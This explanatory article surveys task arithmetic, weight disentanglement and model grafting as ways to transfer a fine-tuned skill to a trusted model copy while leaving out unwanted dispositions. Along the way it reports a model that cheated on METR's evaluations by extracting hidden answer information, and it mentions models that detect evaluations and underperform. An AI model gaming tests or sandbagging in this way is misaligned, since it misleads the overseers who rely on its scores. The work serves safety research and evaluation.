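# Separating skill from disposition in a fine-tuned model's weight changes: task arithmetic and model diffing

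## What would it mean to separate the skill from the disposition in a weight change?

Task arithmetic and model diffing are two families of methods for studying what further training does to an AI model. In task arithmetic, researchers subtract the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before training from its weights after training, then add, scale or reverse the difference to edit a model. Model diffing compares the inner workings of the model before and after training to find out what changed. Both methods matter for AI safety because a model that goes on learning may pick up useful abilities and unwanted tendencies together, and the organisation that runs it may want only the abilities. It would help if the organisation could add just the part of the weight change that carries an ability to an earlier copy that has already passed its safety tests. Whether such a part exists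 is an open question.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A large language model takes in text and uses a long series of arithmetic operations to compute a score for each word fragment that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does. A large model has many billions of them, mostly stored in tables called matrices, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from input to input. A single weight helps compute the activations for a great many inputs, so changing it for one task can also affect how the model performs another.

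Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text over an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, selected dataset, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm makes the highly rated attempts more likely. Each procedure makes whatever weight changes improve the predictions or raise the score, without marking them as abilities or tendencies.

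Full fine-tuning may change every weight in a model. To save memory and compute, many practitioners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrices and learns a correction to each one as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 16 together have about 131,000. The correction can still change every entry of the original matrix, but each of its rows must be a combination of the same 16 vectors.

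A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment, and it can be subtracted from another checkpoint of the same shape. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights, entry by entry, gives the weight delta, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named a task vector.

### Skill and disposition

A skill is what a model can do when it tries, and is measured by success on tasks. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations: its goals, values, traits and habits of conduct. People who design tests for AI systems distinguish "capability" from "propensity" in much the same way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the difference as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do, and provides scoring rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk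 aversion, conscientiousness, altruism and need for power. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, also lists capabilities and propensities as separate properties of a model. In its account of the code, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity.

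Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the distinction into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard curve from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

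P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Now θ is a position on a scale such as risk aversion, and A is a constant that scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between the two limits, which they call the ideal band. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The middle offer is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model picks the $500 offer and a timid one picks the certain $10, so both choose badly even though the arithmetic is easy.

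If b_high goes to infinity, the falling curve flattens to 1 and only the capability curve remains. On this account, a skill is the special case in which a model cannot have too much of a trait. Whether a trait behaves like a skill therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the test, which makes it harder to sort a weight change into skill and disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capability and propensity scores together predicted performance better than either did alone, which is some evidence that the two scores carry different information. However, they relied on controls that a real training run lacks. They prompted models towards one pole or the other to get a range of propensities, and they built deliberately easy items so that ability would not interfere.

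Other researchers use the words differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, defines a capability as any measurable behaviour that a model shows consistently across similar inputs and prompts. Under that definition, reliably flattering users would be a capability. A report of successful "capability transfer" may therefore describe the transfer of a disposition, and readers have to check what the experimenters measured. The same paper separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which the model acquires only by training. If fine-tuning mainly makes a model more likely to use a method it could already carry out on request, its scores go up and it seems to have learned a skill, but much of the change is in its disposition to use the method.

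### Resetting a copy and teaching it

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) examines whether an institution staffed by AI systems of roughly human ability could keep a fixed set of goals for a very long time. Digital error correction can keep a file intact more or less indefinitely, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a system correctly processes new information. A system that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goals were stored separately, learning would leave them unchanged. But humans seem to hold their values as a diffuse mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems do too, new experience might occasionally shift what they value. Goals also have to be specified through other concepts, whose meaning can change as the system learns. The essay acknowledges that such drift might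 be exceptionally rare, but treats it as a risk because nobody can be confident of that.

The obvious remedy, which works for short, self-contained jobs, is to reset each copy as often as necessary to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. But a copy that always returns to the same state never improves, and Forethought's essay grants that constant resetting is incompatible with acting competently. For research and engineering, it proposes a compromise. The institution would experiment extensively to find the "minimal changes to a trusted AI system" that supply a needed fact or skill, then retest the altered system, including for loyalty. The altered copies could then work on a problem for a long time, supervised by copies that had spent much less time on it and had to approve each new insight or design.

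The same difficulty arises for much more ordinary systems. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety evaluation and then keeps learning from its users. After some months, the deployed model is no longer the one the evaluators tested. We can call the tested checkpoint the trusted copy and the updated model the drifted model. The drifted model may well have better skills and an unchanged disposition, but its operators do not know whether it does and cannot find out from the old test results.

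The essay leaves open how to find the minimal changes. One route is to train the trusted copy on a narrow curriculum. This loses whatever the drifted model learned while in use, and training on narrow harmful data can produce broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment). The other route is to isolate the part of the drifted model's weight delta that carries the skill and add it to the trusted copy (grafting).

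### The equation and its many solutions

If the graft is to happen in the weights, the hope behind it fits on one line:

drifted weights = trusted weights + skill delta + disposition delta

The left side and the first term on the right are known because the operator has both checkpoints. Subtracting that term from the left side gives the sum of the two deltas. The individual deltas are hypothetical, and so is the assumption that everything training changed is either skill or disposition.

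Adding the whole difference to the trusted copy exactly recreates the drifted model, with whatever disposition it had. Ilharco and colleagues write an edited model's weights as W + λτ, where W is the model to be edited, τ is the task vector and λ is a scaling factor. They point out that with λ = 1, adding a task vector to the model it started from returns the fine-tuned model. Setting λ to one half halves both the skill delta and the disposition delta. Behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights, so a half-strength edit could in principle keep most of the skill and lose most of the disposition, but that would be luck. Keeping only the skill reliably requires separating the two deltas first.

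A weight change can be split into a skill delta and a disposition delta in infinitely many ways. Adding any vector v of the same length to the skill delta and subtracting it from the disposition delta leaves their sum unchanged. Even assigning the entire change to skill, or to disposition, gives the right sum. To choose among these splits, someone has to specify what each part should do to the model's behaviour, and on which inputs.

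A toy model with two weights shows how behaviour narrows the choice. Let both weights be 0 in the trusted copy and (2, 1) in the drifted model. Let the skill score be the sum of the weights, and let the score for an unwanted trait, such as cutting corners, be the second weight alone. The drifted model then scores 3 for skill and 1 for the trait. A graft that keeps the skill at 3 and the trait at 0 must be (3, 0). This leaves (−1, 1) as the disposition delta, which adds 1 to the trait and nothing to the skill, as it should. The graft can't be cut out of the original change, because its first entry is larger than the one training produced. Keeping only the first entry of the original change gives (2, 0), which loses a third of the skill.

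The toy example also shows that making "minimal changes" is not enough to keep a disposition out, though small edits may have other merits. The smallest change that brings the skill score to 3, measured by ordinary distance, is (1.5, 1.5). It scores 1.5 for cutting corners, which is worse than the drifted model's score.

If the skill score and the trait score depended on the weights in exactly the same way, every change that raised one would raise the other, and no split would exist. The opposite problem is having too many possible splits. A realistic model has billions of weights and perhaps a few thousand test questions, so a vast number of splits would pass every test but differ from one another on untested inputs. Real networks are also not additive like the toy example, so the effect of a skill delta may depend on whether the disposition delta is present. Researchers study whether deltas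 act independently under the name "weight disentanglement", and assuming that they do is a strong assumption about the network.

Even plentiful evidence of behaviour has limits as a guide to skill and disposition. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function, which specifies its goals, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner corresponds loosely to skill and the reward function to disposition. They prove that for any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A chess player who loses every game might be a bad player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose, and the moves would be identical. They argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second reading, because reversing both the planner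 and the reward function yields a pair of about the same complexity. Some of the simplest pairs are also degenerate, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. They conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions that observation cannot provide.

The person doing a graft is better off than the observer in that argument. She has the weights of both models and can rerun either of them as often as she likes. She needs only a model that matches one checkpoint on some inputs and the other checkpoint on the rest, so she does not have to name the drifted model's goals. But she still has to assume that certain inputs measure skill and others measure disposition, and that a model with a low score was trying. These are assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation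 and underperforms on it, and in such a model a disposition would look like a missing skill.

### Three criteria of success

A graft succeeds if it meets three conditions, each with its own comparison.

- **Skill retained:** on the tasks in question, the grafted copy does about as well as the drifted model.
- **Disposition unchanged:** in situations that reveal goals, traits and habits, the grafted copy behaves like the trusted copy.
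- **Nothing else changed:** on all remaining inputs, the grafted copy also behaves like the trusted copy.

The three conditions have to be judged together, because each can be met without separating anything. The trusted copy with no graft perfectly satisfies the conditions on disposition and side effects, and the drifted model perfectly satisfies the condition on skill. Most real attempts will fall somewhere between these two, so an honest report would give all three results.

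The requirement about side effects has a precedent in the control tasks of Ilharco and colleagues, which test an edited model on material that the edit was supposed to leave alone. One of their comparisons shows why such tests are needed. As a baseline for reducing toxic text from GPT-2 Large, an early language model, they trained it to get worse at predicting toxic comments. The share of its output that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to zero because the model had stopped producing language. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

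The requirement that nothing else change can't be taken quite literally. A model that has learned to write a new programming language should also get better at explaining programs in it, and nobody would call that damage. The operator has to define what the skill includes before testing, because otherwise any side effect can be excused afterwards as part of it.

Keeping the trusted copy's disposition is harder, because a new skill creates situations that the trusted copy never faced. The trusted copy may never have broken into another computer only because it did not know how. Its test results are then weak evidence of what it would do with the knowledge, and "behave like the trusted copy" has no clear meaning in the cases that matter most. The operator can ask the fine-tuned model to follow the rules that the trusted copy followed elsewhere, but must then judge what those rules were.

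### Hard cases

Persistence in long tasks is both a skill and a disposition. A model that works through a programming job of many hours needs the ability to keep track of its plan, notice its errors and recover from them. It also needs the tendency to carry on when it could stop and hand in something half-finished. Romero and colleagues include both conscientiousness and need for achievement in their list of propensities. One way to check which part is missing is to tell the model to continue until every test passes. If it then finishes the job, it mostly lacked the inclination, whereas if it continues but goes round in circles, it lacked the ability. The ideal level of persistence is somewhere in the middle, because a model with too little gives up and one with too much uses up its budget or keeps working after someone has asked it to stop. Most benchmarks don't penalize carrying on too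 long, so within them more persistence is simply better and the trait is indistinguishable from skill. A graft would have to transfer the recovery from errors and some of the tendency to carry on, without any reluctance to be interrupted.

Skill and disposition are easier to separate for caution in medical advice, at least on paper. Knowing medicine is a skill, and so is accurately judging how likely an answer is to be right. How sure a model has to be before it answers is a disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place this disposition on a scale from prudence to ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Romero and colleagues report that adding this trait to a set of capability measures affected predictions on benchmarks where half of the questions couldn't be answered from the supplied passage.

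A model's refusal rate can change after a graft even if its caution does not. Suppose a trusted copy answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and so answers 40 questions out of 100 and declines 60. After a graft of medical knowledge, it is that sure on 70 questions and declines only 30. Comparing refusal rates would wrongly suggest that its disposition had changed, and an operator who forced the rate back up to 60% would make the model more cautious than the trusted copy. The graft should preserve the rule that connects the model's confidence to whether it answers, and testing this requires measuring its confidence as well as its answers.

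The third case is a model that exploits a flaw in a test to raise its score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this when measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

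Finding the flaw takes ability, the same ability a company would pay for in a security review. Using that ability against the evident purpose of the task is a matter of disposition. METR counts cheating among the model's undesirable propensities, but notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often it happens. If the skill test gives credit for exploits, a graft that transferred the skill without the cheating would seem to have lost most of the skill, and the operator might discard the result he wanted. A strict scoring rule would instead miss the skill of a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, because it gives that model no credit. The operator would do better to repair the flaw, run the task again, and test separately whether the grafted copy can find such flaws when asked.

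## How does task arithmetic add and remove what a model has learned?

Splitting a single weight delta is hard because researchers know only the sum of its parts. Task arithmetic is easier because they fine-tune the same starting model separately on each task, which gives them one delta per task, and then test what happens when they combine the deltas. A clean combination would show that a network can hold two things it has learned without mixing them. But if even separately trained deltas interfere with each other, there is less reason to expect that anyone could separate a skill from a disposition when both were learned together in one delta.

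### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues defined three operations on task vectors. Each produces a combined vector, τ_new, which takes the place of τ in the formula W + λτ:

- Addition uses τ_new = τ_A + τ_B. The edited model should be able to do both tasks.
- Negation uses τ_new = −τ_A. The edited model should get worse at task A and stay much the same elsewhere.
- Analogy uses τ_new = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), for tasks where A is to B as C is to D. The edited model should get better at D with little or no training data for it.

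Researchers choose the scaling factor λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data (examples not used in training). The edit requires no further training, but choosing λ requires a measure of success, which for negation includes the score on a control task.

Most of the original experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match images with written descriptions and can therefore sort images into any named categories. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, including recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Adding the deltas for two tasks gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight deltas, the best model reached 91.2% on the same measure.

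Negation also worked well on images. In the largest CLIP model tested, ViT-L/14, subtracting a task's delta lowered average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the general image benchmark used as a control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same magnitude in each layer lowered accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%, so the delta's direction caused most of the drop. The random vector also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, which suggests that any change of that size would reduce control accuracy by about as much.

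For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.5. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity by 0.8. Writing toxic text unprompted is closer to a disposition than to a skill, so this is the original experiment nearest to the problem of grafting. But the share of toxic outputs would fall whether the model had lost the inclination to write such text or the ability.

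The gains from analogy were smaller. In one experiment, researchers tried to improve the classification of Yelp reviews as positive or negative without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took a delta from training on labelled Amazon reviews, added a delta from training to predict the text of Yelp reviews, and subtracted the matching delta for Amazon text. For the smallest version of T5, a text model from Google, accuracy was 88.6% after training on Amazon labels alone, 89.9% with the analogy and 91.1% after training on Yelp labels. For the largest version, the figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%, which left little room for improvement. In an image experiment, combining deltas from photographs of two groups of objects and sketches of the first group improved recognition of sketches of the second. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points, about as much as from collecting and labelling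 a hundred examples.

Ilharco and colleagues suggest that adding deltas works because deltas for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. The exceptions fit this idea, since the deltas for three digit-reading tasks resembled each other, as did those for two sets of satellite images. However, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many millions of dimensions, so the observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Whether a delta disturbs another task depends on how the network responds to that task's inputs, which the angle between two deltas does not measure.

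### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out what has to be true of a network for the arithmetic to be clean. Suppose that each task has its own set of inputs and that the sets do not overlap. Write f(x; W) for the output of a network with weights W on input x. For two tasks, the requirement is:

- f(x; W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; W + λ₁τ₁) when x is an input of task 1
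- f(x; W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; W + λ₂τ₂) when x is an input of task 2
- f(x; W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; W) when x belongs to neither task

Given a picture of a traffic sign, the network should behave as if only the traffic-sign delta had been added. This is possible exactly when the output is a sum of parts, one for each delta, and each part is zero outside its own task's inputs. This property is called weight disentanglement. It is close to a restatement of what clean arithmetic means, but researchers can measure it.

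For each task, they measure how often a model with both deltas and a model with only that task's delta give different answers. The disentanglement error is the sum of the two rates. For CLIP, it is small when both scaling factors are small and rises when they go above 1, which helps explain why the best λ is usually below 1. A low error doesn't mean the answers are right, since a network could be perfectly disentangled and still be bad at every task.

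Weight disentanglement appears to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with random starting weights, the smallest one averaged 48.5% on single tasks after fine-tuning. With the sum of its deltas added to its starting weights, it scored 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

Pretrained networks are only partly disentangled. Ilharco and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the smaller CLIP model ViT-B/32's accuracy on its new task from 48.3% to 90.2% on average, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2%. A disentangled delta would have left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. The larger ViT-L/14 lost only 2.9 points, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found more disentanglement in larger models.

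The definition is hard to apply to skill and disposition because it assumes that the inputs of the two tasks do not overlap. That is reasonable for satellite photographs and handwritten digits, but a single request to fix a program can reveal both how well a model codes and whether it cuts corners. An operator can choose some test prompts for skill and others for disposition, but disposition may still affect the model's responses to the skill prompts.

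### Why adding weights resembles adding activations

Neural networks are full of non-linear steps, so it is surprising that adding weights has such orderly effects. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a regularity that accounts for part of it. Take two models, with weights W₁ and W₂, that started from the same pretrained checkpoint and learned different tasks. Mix their weights in proportions m and 1 − m. At every layer, the activations of the mixed model are approximately the same mixture of the two models' activations:

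activations(m·W₁ + (1 − m)·W₂) ≈ m · activations(W₁) + (1 − m) · activations(W₂)

They call this cross-task linearity. It implies that when two deltas are added to a model, its activations at each layer are roughly the average of those of two models, each with one of the deltas added at double strength. To test whether averaged activations are enough to do both tasks, they averaged the ninth-block activations of two edited CLIP models and passed the result through the remaining layers of the original pretrained model. This hybrid performed comparably on the two tasks, whereas activations from only one edited model supported only one task. Negation has a similar explanation, since subtracting a delta from the weights approximately subtracts, at each layer, the change in activations that adding it would have caused.

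In their experiments, more pretraining and greater similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning data both improved the approximation. Similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues argue that weight disentanglement roughly follows from cross-task linearity. Their theorem shows that the output is approximately a sum with a separate term for each delta. A graft also requires each term to be zero on other tasks' inputs, which the theorem doesn't show. A skill delta could therefore add a separate term to the output and still change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the skill.

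### An example with three weights

For example, in a linear model with three weights and one output, editing the weights changes the output by the dot product of the delta (the change in the weights) and the input. The dot product is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

In the easiest case, inputs that test the skill are (1, 0, 0) and inputs that test the disposition are (0, 1, 0). Training produces the delta (2, −1, 0), which changes the skill output by 2 and the disposition output by −1. Keeping only the first entry of the delta gives (2, 0, 0). The skill output still changes by 2 and the disposition output does not change, so the separation is exact.

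Now suppose that both kinds of input also use the third weight. Skill inputs are (1, 0, 1), disposition inputs are (0, 1, 1), and the delta is (1, −2, 1). The changes are the same as before:

- skill: 1·1 + 0·(−2) + 1·1 = 2
- disposition: 0·1 + 1·(−2) + 1·1 = −1

Deleting the second weight's entry reverses the disposition change instead of removing it, even though that weight affects only the disposition. The result is (1, 0, 1), which keeps the skill change of 2 but gives a disposition change of +1, because the deleted entry had been outweighing the effect of the third. The delta (2, 0, 0) would have separated the two perfectly, but as in the earlier model with two weights, deleting entries from the original delta can't produce it. None of the eight ways of keeping or deleting the three entries gives a skill change of 2 and a disposition change of 0.

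But halving the second entry works. The resulting delta, (1, −1, 1), changes the skill output by 2 and the disposition output by 0. The operator would have to measure the edit's effect on disposition inputs to know that half was the right amount, because the size of the entry doesn't indicate it. The example also shows why perpendicular deltas don't guarantee a separation of skill from disposition. The pieces (1, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 0) are perpendicular and add up to the original delta, yet the first piece changes the disposition output.

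Finally, suppose the skill and the disposition are both measured on the same input, say (1, 0, 1). Every delta then changes both by the same amount, so no edit can separate them. A real language model produces a long text rather than one number, so someone could judge whether a program works from one part of the output and whether the model was honest about its tests from another. An edit might then change one and not the other, even on a single prompt, but weight disentanglement as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define it does not cover this case.

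### Training in the tangent space

Near a given set of weights, any smooth network behaves approximately like the linear model in the example:

f(x; W + τ) ≈ f(x; W) + τ · ∇f(x; W)

The gradient ∇f(x; W) lists, for each weight, how fast the output on x would change if that weight moved slightly. It plays the role that the input played in the three-weight example. All the functions this formula can produce as τ varies form the network's tangent space at W.

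Some researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a linear approximation of the network stays accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying deltas from ordinary fine-tuning to the linear approximation instead of the real network. Accuracy after adding all eight deltas fell from 71.4% to 57.1% on ViT-B/32, so the non-linear part of the network matters. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' proposal that networks are roughly linear maps. Both findings can probably hold, because mixed activations can match closely while the remaining error is still large enough to change many answers.

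The linear version was less accurate than the real network on each task, but its deltas interfered less with each other. After the addition, it kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, while the real network kept 76.5%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear version from the start, so that training could find deltas suited to it. This recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy, and the model with all eight deltas added now reached 76.5% accuracy, better than the ordinary method. Negation improved more. With ImageNet accuracy almost the same under both methods, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% under the ordinary method. For ViT-L/14 the figures were 7.9% and 18.0%, although the benefit for addition shrank as models got larger.

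Linearised training roughly doubles the time for each training step. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, measured 0.70 seconds per step for linearised training of ViT-B/32 against 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning, with peak memory of 10.2 gibibytes against 6.5. The edited model also has to run in its linear form, which adds computation to every use.

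### Interference between deltas

Interference occurs when fine-tuning on one task changes weights that another task relies on. Iurada and colleagues point out that linear training does not rule this out. In a linear model the effects of two deltas always add up, but each delta can still affect every input. To prevent interference, a delta must also satisfy a second condition:

τ₁ · ∇f(x; W) = 0 for every input x that belongs to another task

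In the second case of the three-weight example, (2, 0, 0) meets this condition on the disposition inputs and (1, 0, 1) does not. Enforcing the condition directly would require data from all the other tasks during training, which is rarely practical. Iurada and colleagues instead look for weights whose gradients are close to zero on every task. They score each weight by its average squared gradient and find that mostly the same weights score lowest, whichever task's data they use. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of weights for one task barely affected the model's accuracy on the others.

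TaLoS trains only weights that individually have little influence on the model's output, and freezes the other 90% to 99% of the network. Together, the trained weights have enough influence for the model to learn the task. After the weight changes from eight tasks were added to ViT-B/32, the model kept 90.7% of its single-task accuracy with TaLoS, compared with 85.9% with linearised training and 76.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

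TaLoS has to be in place before training begins, but the operator of a drifted model already has a delta. Even if used from the start, TaLoS would not separate a skill from a bad habit that the same training examples teach. Restricting the changes to insensitive weights could protect the rest of the model, but it would put both the skill and the habit into those weights. These experiments avoid the problem because each delta comes from a dataset for one task. Other methods mask or rescale some entries of a finished delta, which is closer to what a graft would need.

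### How related tasks change the result

The experiments described so far mostly combine tasks that have little to do with each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, worked out what happens when tasks are related. Their theorems concern a transformer with one layer and one attention head, including its non-linear steps. Each task is a choice between two labels. Some tokens in an input match a pattern, others match its exact opposite, and the label depends on which of these two groups is larger. The remaining tokens are irrelevant.

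The relation between two tasks is then a single number r, the dot product of their patterns. It is 1 if the patterns are identical, 0 if the tasks are unrelated, and negative if evidence for a label in one task counts against it in the other. The edited model receives the whole of the first delta and a multiple of the second:

new weights = W + τ₁ + λτ₂

Li and colleagues prove that this model does well on both tasks if r is zero or positive and λ is at least 1 − r plus a small constant. With r = 0.5, about half of the second delta is enough, because the first delta already provides part of what the second task needs. A very large λ harms performance on the first task. If r is negative, they find no value of λ that makes the model good at both.

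Removing the second task while keeping the first works under almost the opposite conditions. For unrelated tasks, λ can be zero or negative, but not too far below zero. For contradictory tasks, a moderate negative value works. For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees success only when the alignment is weak, and then only by adding little or none of the second delta. The first delta also encodes some of the second task, and subtracting more of the second delta would damage the first task.

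To check this in a larger network, they trained a vision transformer to decide whether coloured digits were odd or even. They varied how strongly red and green correlated with odd and even in each dataset to make two tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory. The table gives the accuracy on both tasks at the best value of λ for each purpose.

| Relation between the tasks | Learning both: task 1 / task 2 | Forgetting task 2: task 1 / task 2 |
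|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

Forgetting succeeded almost perfectly for unrelated tasks, where the score fell close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It failed for aligned tasks, where the best attempt left the second task at 90.5%. For contradictory tasks, the score fell to 5.0%, well below guessing. The model had reversed its answers and gave the wrong label nearly every time, presumably because it was following the colour rule of the first task. An operator who looked only at how far the score had fallen could wrongly conclude that the model had simply forgotten the second task.

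They found the same pattern in text with Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They first trained it on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. Then they subtracted a delta from training on the first Harry Potter novel alone, and measured how closely the model's continuations followed each book. The score fell by 37% for the first novel, which was the target, and almost as much, 35%, for the second. It fell by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. When they repeated the experiment with LoRA deltas, the scores fell by 36%, 24% and 14%. Their theory allows for such low-rank deltas because, in the simplified model, each task depends on a single pattern and a rank-one change captures most of the effect of training.

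The theory also covers tasks for which no delta exists, which gives analogy a stronger theoretical basis. If the pattern of a new task partly overlaps with the patterns of old ones, a suitable weighted sum of the old deltas can solve it. In one test with coloured digits, two deltas used alone gave 88.1% and 45.1% accuracy on a new task. Adding 1.2 times the first and subtracting 0.6 times the second raised accuracy to 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from training on the new task directly. However, the researchers had to test many combinations on the new task to find those two multipliers.

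The aligned case is the worrying one for a graft, because a skill and a disposition learned from the same examples may well depend on the same input features. The model that exploits flaws in its tests is a likely example, since its success rate and its cheating both depend on noticing the flaws. If r is high for such a pair, adding both is easy but removing only one is hard. The theorems do not give the value of r for any real skill and disposition, and a one-layer model with one pattern per task may be a poor guide to a network where a skill or a disposition could depend on thousands of features.

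### How far the arithmetic holds in language models

The clearest successes come from image classifiers, and results for language models are less consistent. Iurada and colleagues ran the same tests on both. Subtracting an ordinary delta cut ViT-L/14's accuracy on the target task from 65.5% to 20.6%. T5-Large's accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 41.5%, or to 37.2% with TaLoS, their best method. Linearised training, which had helped greatly with images, barely improved negation in T5-Large and made addition worse. Adding the deltas for several language tasks gave 69.4% accuracy with linearised training, against 75.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

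Fine-tuning the T5 models on one language task did relatively little harm to their performance on others, whichever method the researchers used. In this respect they did better than the image models. A delta can therefore leave other tasks mostly unharmed and still be hard to subtract. A graft depends more on limiting harm to other tasks than on easy subtraction, provided that someone already has a delta for the skill alone.

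In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) regard a shared pretrained starting point as the most important condition for successfully combining models' weights. One reason is that the units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore store the same feature in different places, and adding their weights entry by entry mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep its unit order. A trusted copy and a drifted model descended from it meet the condition automatically, while moving a delta to an unrelated model takes extra work.

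Distance is the other reason. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how much worse the average of two models can be than the models themselves:

loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (L/8) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖W₁ − W₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the loss that the bound allows. Short fine-tuning runs keep models close together, so the bound is useful for them. It is weaker for a model that has kept learning for months, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates, which move the weights further at each step, damaged sums of deltas more than they damaged the individual models.

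Merging is now common among developers of open models. Song and Zheng list model families with up to 405 billion weights among the usual starting points and report that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. This is good evidence that skills can survive being combined, but weaker evidence for weight disentanglement, because leaderboard scores don't measure what else changed. The direct tests of task arithmetic used much smaller models: GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, with fewer than a billion weights each, and Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion. Their deltas also came from training on fixed examples, whereas developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

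## Where in the weights does a newly learned skill sit?

Task arithmetic adds or subtracts a whole delta, but a graft needs only the part that carries the skill. The simplest such part would be a subset of the weights. If fine-tuning put a skill into a few thousand weights and everything else into others, an operator could transfer only those few thousand to the trusted copy. Researchers have found small subsets that carry most of a skill, but few of the experiments test whether those subsets also carry anything else.

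### Model grafting

The idea of copying selected weights comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, who named it model grafting. They take a model before and after fine-tuning and a mask, which is a list with a 0 or a 1 for every weight. The grafted model takes the fine-tuned value wherever the mask has a 1 and keeps the original value wherever it has a 0:

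grafted weights = mask ⊙ W_fine-tuned + (1 − mask) ⊙ W_original

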